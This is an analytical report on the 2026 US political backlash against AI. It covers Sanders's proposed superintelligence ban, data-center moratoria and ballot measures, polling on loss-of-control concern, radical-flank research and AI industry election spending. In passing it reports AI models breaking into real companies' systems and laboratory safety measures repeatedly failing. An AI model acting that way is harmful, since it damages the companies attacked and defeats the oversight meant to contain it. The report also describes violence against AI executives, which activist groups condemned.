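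Some safety advocates feared the alliance because they expected the public to see a ban on building data centers as an environmental measure, whatever Sanders said about extinction. Opponents could then describe every later safety bill the same way. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, thought an alliance would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and cited data centers' water use as one point of disagreement between the two sides. Even PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt and welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI, was cautious. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, said that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that his group had to avoid the same result "at all costs".

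The New Republic raised a similar concern on behalf of local campaigns. A Republican legislator led a bipartisan push for a moratorium in Michigan, and the Missouri Farm Bureau wants rural people to decide what companies build on farmland. They agree with their progressive neighbors that the people who live with a project should have a say in it. They may not agree about climate justice or redistributing wealth, and a bill built around those goals could make the campaign feel like "someone else's cause".

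Dropping those goals might hold the local coalitions together, but it wouldn't do much for AI safety, because a county with the right to refuse a data center also has the right to accept one, even if it runs dangerous models.

A reader of Purser's article pointed out that coalitions can survive a lot of mutual dislike. The movement to build more housing, for example, includes libertarians who care about property rights and socialists who care about rents, and they stay together because they all want more homes. The comparison is less encouraging than the reader intended, because the groups that oppose AI don't yet share a goal.

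The backlash has spread to the right. Soon after Sanders's Guardian op-ed, a conservative advocate of free markets argued in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that the real divide was between citizens and the systems built to control them. By August 2026, anger over data centers had made both Democrats and Republicans skeptical of AI, according to *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026). Axios reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and that the party's nominee for governor of Pennsylvania wanted a pause.

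A year earlier, Leicht had predicted in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans would find such a turn difficult, because they were in power while AI was becoming a bigger issue and didn't want to lose their allies and donors in the technology industry. He was mostly right about the Trump administration, but candidates who had to face voters moved faster than he expected.

These Republicans supported a pause on construction, though, so they are better evidence of a bipartisan backlash than of bipartisan concern about loss of control. Conservatives were divided on loss of control. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argued that the safety movement's ideas couldn't meaningfully reduce the risks. The article appeared under photographs of Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the kind of association that skeptics of the alliance had feared. But Altman's inclusion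 makes it hard to present the idea as purely left-wing.

### When radicals help moderates

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for what an extreme group does to the reputation of moderates in the same movement. The group can help the moderates, because their demands look reasonable by comparison and officials would rather deal with them, but it can also hurt them if the public decides that the whole movement is extreme.

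*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one, because the moderate group seemed less extreme by contrast. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical goals.

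*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people identify less with the movement and so support its cause less. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding about moderates, because extreme tactics could reduce overall support for a cause while shifting some of the remaining support to its moderate groups.

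Something similar may have happened in Britain. Insulate Britain activists blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked them for it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue. Transformer reported that more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

The size of the radical group may also matter. *Strength in Weakness* argues that weak radical flanks tend to help a movement because moderates can play good cop to the radicals' bad cop. Strong ones tend to confuse the movement's message and damage its credibility, and moderates can't plausibly deny ties to them.

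Sanders doesn't fit this research very well. His goals are radical, but he pursues them with bills and speeches, so the experiments on radical tactics are weak evidence about his effect. He is also far better known than any of the moderates he is supposed to help. If *Strength in Weakness* is right, his fame could hurt the safety groups, because voters may learn about the subject from him and assume the groups all want what he wants.

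In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht objected that Sanders had no moderates to help. Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman were rejecting a pause outright rather than proposing a gentler one. He also thought that a moderate who borrowed from Sanders would take the popular concern about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. In climate policy, a diluted version of a radical demand usually still cuts emissions, but a diluted AI bill might do nothing about the most dangerous systems.

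### Violence and reputations

Safety advocates were arguing about radicals before Sanders proposed any bill. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that reportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned all violence.

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence contradicted everything it stood for. Many people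 outside the field were less troubled, and some joked on social media about contributing to the suspect's bail.

Transformer argued that the attack was a reason to organize more people. Safety advocates had told the public that AI might kill everyone but had not yet offered an effective way to prevent it. Political organizing gives frightened people an alternative to violence. The climate movement has warned of disaster for decades, and attacks on oil executives haven't risen in step with its growth.

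This is plausible, but the suspect had already found an activist group and reportedly spent two years in its forum. The case doesn't disprove the argument, because posting messages is very different from canvassing or lobbying. It does weaken one reason for avoiding populists. The suspect had written about extinction, not jobs or electricity bills, so safety groups would have faced questions about him even if they had avoided Sanders.

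Sherman's experience shows how quickly established groups back away from this kind of risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center had good reason to let him go, but speaking to a mass audience usually means using simpler and angrier language than researchers like.

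PauseAI tries to limit the danger by forbidding its members to break the law. A coalition can't enforce such a rule on everyone who attends its protests, and enforcement becomes harder as the coalition grows.

### How the predictions turned out

Leicht made his predictions before the hacking incidents became the center of the debate, and before Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence. They have a mixed record:

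| What Leicht expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nearby causes would take over from safety | Sanders and Casar wrote a bill almost entirely about loss of control, but most Democrats still preferred to talk about data centers |
| No moderates would offer a gentler version | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a mild bill on rogue AI the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs |
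| Politicians would condemn a pause to look reasonable | Warner and Fetterman did in March, but of nearly 20 possible presidential candidates in August, almost none did |
| If a pause passed, it would be a crude one | Congress passed nothing, but New York adopted a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers |

The first two rows count against Leicht's forecast, but they don't prove that the alliance worked. Sanders changed his emphasis after AI models broke into real companies' systems, and the same news may have influenced Gottheimer and Lawler. A bill's wording also doesn't show what its sponsors would give up to pass it. The New York moratorium fits Leicht's forecast better. It is the first large pause to pass, and it limits construction, as many local opponents wanted, rather than the training of dangerous models.

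He had also hoped that companies would agree to sensible rules once they saw what populists might do to them. On September 12, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk responded favorably. The timing suggests that political pressure helped. But Altman had already said in August that OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the change mainly to developments inside the companies, where models were speeding up the development of their successors and safety measures kept failing.

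Some people opposed letting the companies set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that competition was pushing developers to take risks, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His point is close to Sanders's complaint about billionaires, and it is a good reason to want pressure from outside the industry.

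Leicht has become more open to slowing AI development, though not to a populist pause. He told ChinaTalk that an indefinite halt would crash the stock market, so no politician would pass one. But he saw merit in a coordinated slowdown, in which companies moved some of their computing power from training new models to running existing ones. In September he said that companies would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, and that independent evaluators inside the laboratories could check that they kept to it. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to cooperation, stop any company from breaking the agreement, and eventually extend it to other countries. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, although Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thought Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies saw similar dangers in their own models.

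That plan depends on politicians almost as much as Sanders's does. In the summer, Leicht thought that good safety policy needed little public pressure, because AI's hacking abilities had alarmed senior officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By mid-September, he reported that Trump wasn't interested in a slowdown and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. McCoy would say that members of Congress won't hurry until enough of their voters ask them to.

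## Does anger over jobs and data centers crowd out concern about loss of control?

Anger over jobs and data centers doesn't seem to have made Americans less worried about losing control of AI, although no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Since 2023, liberals have become much more worried that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' level of worry has hardly changed. Frontier safety advocates have more reason to fear that people who worry about all of AI's dangers will put their political effort into jobs, children and the local environment rather than loss of control.

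### Two ways that worries could interact

The displacement hypothesis is that people have limited room for worry, so each speech about jobs or power bills leaves voters a little less concerned about loss of control. For example, a woman who has just learned that a data center could raise her electricity bill may give less thought to whether anyone can control the AI models it runs.

The spread hypothesis is that distrust of AI companies carries over from one subject to another. A resident who decides that a company misled her town about its electricity use may also stop believing the company's promises that its models are safe.

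The two hypotheses predict different things:

| Evidence | If worries displace each other | If distrust spreads |
|---|---|---|
| People read about job losses or data centers | They become less concerned about loss of control | They become more concerned about it |
| The backlash grows over several years | Concern about loss of control falls | Concern about loss of control rises |
| Researchers compare people at one time | Those angriest about data centers worry less about control | Those angriest about data centers worry more about control |

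Worries about jobs and about loss of control could also be independent, in which case reading about jobs would not change concern about loss of control. The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, because anxious people tend to worry about many things.

Some evidence suggests that distrust could spread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. It argues that many people see AI as part of an economy that is making their lives harder and less secure. Consistent with this, a Quinnipiac University poll (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to view AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. But people with low incomes also have less money to fall back on if they lose a job, so they could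 fear AI without distrusting anyone.

People can also worry about several issues equally but have time to act on only one. Even if anger about data centers made people more worried about loss of control, opposing data centers could still take up the time they would have spent acting on that worry.

### The nearest experiment tested the opposite direction

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists tested a common complaint on the left, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

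Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result.

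| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people take immediate harms less seriously. The only sign that they did was the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four false positives at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Only the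 two increases in Study 1 and the 0.25 in Study 3 were clearly significant.

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that people's fears about AI usually don't compete. But the experiments show only that reading about extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. Sanders's critics in the safety movement worry about the opposite effect, that hearing about present harms will reduce concern about extinction.

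The result may not hold in that direction. Participants already thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and could connect job losses or misinformation to things they had seen. Such beliefs are hard to change, but people who have given little thought to loss of control might forget about it more easily.

Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer this question, because one group of participants read only headlines about immediate harms. They chart this group's ratings of existential risk but don't estimate how the headlines affected those ratings. Another researcher could estimate this effect from their published data. That would still be an imperfect test of Sanders's message, because the headlines didn't concern electricity bills or billionaires, and participants answered right after reading them.

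Politics also involves more than individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument, but adds that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a Senate committee with time for only one AI hearing has to choose one subject, even if voters worry about several dangers.

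### Why extinction comes last in message tests

Several researchers have tested which warnings about AI would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, two weeks after the HELP report came out. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

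Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, known as maximum difference scaling, is good at finding the most persuasive message but can't show how worried people are. If everyone in a survey rated their worry about jobs at 9 out of 10, about children at 8 and about extinction at 7, they would all say yes when asked whether extinction worried them. They would also all pick extinction when asked which of the three was least compelling.

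Transformer seems to have overlooked this difference when it reported that, in a Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic ranked existential risk last among its AI concerns. Seismic, where Trippenbach works, is a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI. Transformer may have meant this test, which measured how compelling people found different messages, but young adults didn't put existential risk last in it.

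A British experiment found a similar order. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, gives these scores on the lab's index:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
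| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores appear to be relative, with the most effective subject set at 100, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The British scores help explain why data centers have drawn larger crowds than layoffs. Residents can also object to a data center at a planning meeting, whereas job losses are harder to campaign on. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk of losing them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

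These tests suggest that loss of control would compete poorly for people's time, but they don't show that campaigns about other subjects reduce concern about it. Social Change Lab had already assigned people at random to read about different harms, so it could have tested this fairly easily by asking everyone afterward how much they worried about losing control of AI. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to measure people's intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

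### Did concern about loss of control fall from 67% to 36%?

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Seismic surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. This statistic would be strong evidence that anger over jobs and data centers is crowding out that concern, if it were reliable.

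There is good reason to doubt this two-year decline. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single survey can't show a change over two years, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier one. The post doesn't identify that survey or give the wording of either question, so readers can't tell whether the two surveys asked the same question in the same countries.

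The Seismic Foundation's own accounts don't support the claim either. Its press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, but mentions no fall in concern about control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as one of several in which concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%.

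Asking a different question could produce a fall that large even if nobody changed their mind. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of polls from several countries, groups questions by subject and averages the share of people who agree. The average is 61.6% for concern about superintelligence and loss of control, 49.2% for concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 28.2% for perceived risk of extinction. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 33 points, slightly more than the supposed fall of 31 points.

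Even if concern had fallen, the populist campaign couldn't have caused the drop, because the survey took place four months before Sanders's staff published the HELP report.

### What the polls of 2026 show

A year into that campaign, polls found majorities worried about many aspects of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. In May, a Gallup poll had already found 70% opposed to local data centers, and Giella reported that nearly half of Americans were strongly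 opposed.

These results are compatible with extinction finishing last in the message tests, because people can be concerned about a danger they think is fairly unlikely. Participants in the Zurich experiments thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones but would matter about as much if they happened. People can also tell a pollster they are concerned about human survival without ranking it against their other concerns, whereas picking the most compelling message requires choosing one over the others.

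Direct questions can make concern look deeper than it is. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* reports that 37% of about 5,600 American adults surveyed in early 2025 worried "only a little bit" about AI's possible effects, and 19% didn't worry at all. Some of them would probably have said yes if a pollster had asked whether a threat to human survival concerned them. The gap between these results and Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore partly due to the different questions, and can't measure how much opinion changed between the two surveys.

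Even people who are very concerned about AI may mainly fear its misuse rather than AI acting by itself. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". A voter with that fear might be satisfied with laws against fraud and AI-designed weapons and see no need to limit how capable models become.

Separate polls can't show whether anger at data centers spreads to concern about loss of control. If 70% of Americans still opposed a local data center in September, when 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 43% must have held both views (70 + 73 − 100). If the two views were unrelated, about 51% would have held both (70% of 73%). A larger overlap would mean that people who held one view were more likely to hold the other, and a smaller one would mean the opposite. To measure the overlap,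 a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions and publish how many held both views.

Changes over time are a little more informative. The number of community groups fighting data centers more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, concern about human survival should have been rare by September, but most people said they had it. Anger over jobs and data centers could still have kept that number lower than it would otherwise have been, because the summer's hacking incidents may have raised concern enough to hide a smaller drop.

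Internet searches are weak evidence that attention to one danger can increase attention to another. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025 alongside a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide", which followed news coverage of a teenager's death. They treat the rise in extinction searches as a side effect of that story. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, also rose. If attention were strictly limited, people shocked by the suicide should have searched less for extinction. But some may just have been following links in the news, and search numbers don't show what anyone believed.

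### Has opinion polarized?

Liberals and conservatives now disagree much more about whether AI could end humanity. The figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* show the change:

| Share concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

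Liberals' concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points, even though they were probably the most likely to hear Sanders and his allies talk about billionaires, jobs and electricity bills. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic anger strongly crowds out concern about loss of control. But Sanders was also warning them about superintelligence, so his economic message may have had no effect on their concern about the end of humanity.

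The spread hypothesis doesn't explain why conservatives did not also become more concerned about humanity's future. Many of them oppose data centers too, and they heard about the same hacking incidents. If either were enough to raise that concern, it should have risen among conservatives as well. They might discount warnings of extinction that come from Sanders, or trust a Republican president to deal with any real danger.

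The YouGov comparison doesn't show that Sanders caused the split. It starts more than two years before the HELP report, and the gap could have begun at any time since. Trump's return to office in January 2025 is another possible cause, because people tend to worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the government overseeing it. To isolate Sanders's influence, researchers would need a series of polls asking the same question before and after October 2025, preferably of the same people.

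The parties are closer on what to do. AP-NORC's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), says majorities of both Democrats and Republicans held that view. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, more than half of them must have agreed, even if everyone else did. A related Quinnipiac poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

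"Standards" and "guardrails" are vague enough to appeal to people who would disagree about an actual bill. Agreement might shrink quickly if pollsters described a ban with prison sentences and named Sanders as its sponsor. But the results suggest that safety advocates could still find an audience among Republican voters, perhaps with different messages. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

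### A study that could separate the hypotheses

A better experiment would randomly divide a representative sample of American adults into four groups. One would read an article about job losses, another about a data center raising electricity bills, and another about loss of control. The fourth would read something unrelated to AI. The articles should be about equally long and alarming, because otherwise a difference between groups might reflect how long or frightening the articles were.

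Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were about people losing control of AI. Lower concern among those who had read about jobs or data centers than among those who had read the unrelated article would support displacement, while higher concern would support the spread hypothesis. The group that read about loss of control would show whether the rating could detect any change.

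The sample would need to be large, since an article about jobs would probably have only a small effect on views about control. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. With the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

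Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in total. That is about twice the size of either of the first two Zurich experiments, so a university or a large foundation could afford it.

Half of each group could read the article presented as a summary of a speech by Sanders, and the other half could read the same text without his name. If his name made Republicans less concerned about loss of control, that would support the fear that his leadership is making the subject partisan. Reliably comparing the effect of his name on Republicans and Democrats would take an even larger sample.

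The participants should also have to choose between two bills. One would stop data-center construction but let companies train any model they liked in existing buildings. The other would let construction continue but require government approval for the most dangerous training. Researchers could offer to send a real message supporting the chosen bill to each participant's member of Congress. They could also repeat all the questions a month later to see whether the effects lasted.

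The choice between bills matters because reading about data centers could make people both more afraid of uncontrollable AI and more likely to choose the construction ban. In that case, Sanders would be right that anger at the companies makes voters more receptive to his warnings, and Leicht would be right that those voters might accept a law that does little about the danger.

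## What has the backlash changed in elections and law?

The backlash has changed local rules on data centers far more than anything else. In 2026, voters in dozens of communities sided against data centers, and New York paused construction of the largest ones for a year. The two main state laws on dangerous AI models passed their legislatures before the populist campaign began. Workers have gained little from the backlash. Critics of the AI industry did well in the November elections, but so did Democrats in general. Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and opponents on the left and right have helped stop them. A bill that preserved local control of data centers could divide those opponents.

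### The ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a summary for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, sorted the 40 by what they did:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
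| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Refused to rezone land or allow data centers on it | 5 |
| Rejected a village's terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |

Nine of these measures have no legal force, but most of the others are real obstacles. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary business data center but not one built to train frontier AI. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

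Sanders cites a larger figure, 46 of 47, which he called "an unmistakable message" in his December speech. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, shows that this count covers the whole year up to November 13, which adds six earlier votes, all in favor of limits. One was in Monterey Park, a California city of 60,000, where early results in June pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban, as Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*.

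The figure was already out of date when Sanders used it. On December 1, the day before his speech, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures authorizing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). That brought the count to 46 of 49.

The results still can't show what the whole country thinks. Ohio had 21 of the 41 November measures and Illinois had seven. Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Many of the votes therefore took place where opponents were already organized. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data-center development, a little above the 70% opposition Gallup found nationally.

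The exceptions also don't clearly show support for data centers. In Harwood, North Dakota, residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor denied this was a simple referendum on data centers. The measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center the town had already approved. In Clarksville, construction had begun before the vote, which concerned only how to finance the project.

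A local ban can stop a project without reducing the number of data centers in the country. Developers canceled more than 25 projects worth over $50 billion in total in 2025 after local opposition, according to an analysis by the news site Heatmap cited in Understanding AI. But after one developer gave up on Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar data center a hundred miles north. If enough towns refuse, land with a good power supply will become harder to find and construction will slow, but nobody has measured how close the country is to that point.

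### Sherrod Brown's campaign in Ohio

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, won the state's other seat in 2026 after making data centers a central part of his campaign. He called his opponent, the Republican senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio has more than 200 data centers, and 71% of residents told pollsters in October that they favored a temporary ban on building more.

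Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Sherrod Brown's victory in Ohio is weak evidence for this, because Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Texas, South Carolina, Iowa and Kansas, and voters already knew Brown well from his 18 years as a senator. Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, lost even though he supported a one-year moratorium.

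It was also unclear whether data centers influenced the 2025 elections, when Democrats who promised lower electricity rates won seats on Georgia's utility commission. Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. For Ohio, a researcher could compare Brown's gains in towns that voted on data centers with those in similar towns that didn't. Larger gains in the first group would suggest that the issue helped him, though those towns may have been angrier to begin with.

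Brown's campaign will probably influence other politicians, whether or not attacking data centers won him votes. He won in a state that Trump had won three times, which may give cautious senators enough confidence that the issue is safe.

### The industry's money

AI companies and their executives funded campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign records for The Intercept, describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favors light regulation and got much of its money from OpenAI's president and investors. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and his company gave millions to a related nonprofit on the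 condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Leading the Future was the richer of the two. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42% of it went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept's findings, quotes him as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores had reason to look for some benefit in his loss, but the industry did become much quieter afterward.

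By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network had reported $34 million in hand. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The super PACs may also have avoided contested races because they could gain allies inexpensively by giving a little help to candidates who were almost certain to win, a strategy that Molly White has documented among cryptocurrency groups.

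White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals are weak evidence about AI, however, because cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to defeat Brown. Without that race, the industries spent more on winners than on losers.

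The contests with substantial AI money are more informative:

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
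| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; later $612,000 against her from a group that wants stronger regulation | Buckhout lost the general election |

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First's own candidate lost in Alabama, and every Republican in the table was running in a terrible year for Republicans. The safest conclusion is that AI money couldn't overcome a strong national swing. It may have mattered more in the primaries, where candidates from the same party compete and fewer people vote.

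### When safety money opposed the Sanders wing

In at least one primary, supporters of AI regulation spent money against a candidate whom Sanders had endorsed. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly beat that candidate, the progressive challenger Nida Allam, in March 2026. Foushee's backers included a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, according to Understanding AI.

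Carson's side had an understandable reason to help Foushee, since she was one of the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI and so was likely to have some influence over a federal law. But Allam's supporters could see the race as an AI company's money defeating a progressive, because Public First depends partly on people who run Anthropic. That same month, Ocasio-Cortez had urged Democrats to refuse "AI money". Taken literally, such a pledge would also cover donations from executives who want regulation.

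The race for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco was a less direct contest. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's main AI safety bills, faced Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. Barmann (2026) reported in *Chakrabarti Concedes Race for SF's Congressional Seat* that Chakrabarti spent a great deal of his own money, finished a distant third in the June primary and conceded the next day.

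In November, Wiener beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (projected by CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Campaign filings showed at least $18 million behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan (Zhou and Gilman, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026). Wiener was already well known for his work on housing, so his victory doesn't show that San Franciscans prefer AI safety to economic populism.

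Both winners will join Casar, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez in the House when Democrats take control. Wiener could become a useful link between the two camps because he knows how to write a frontier safety law and will need progressive votes to pass one, though the primaries may have made those votes harder to get.

### What became law

States and towns have passed nearly all of the new rules. They fall into three groups that have developed at very different speeds:

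| | Adopted | Blocked or still pending |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center limits | New York's one-year moratorium; local bans and pauses | Maine's moratorium, which the governor vetoed; a proposed ban in Ohio |
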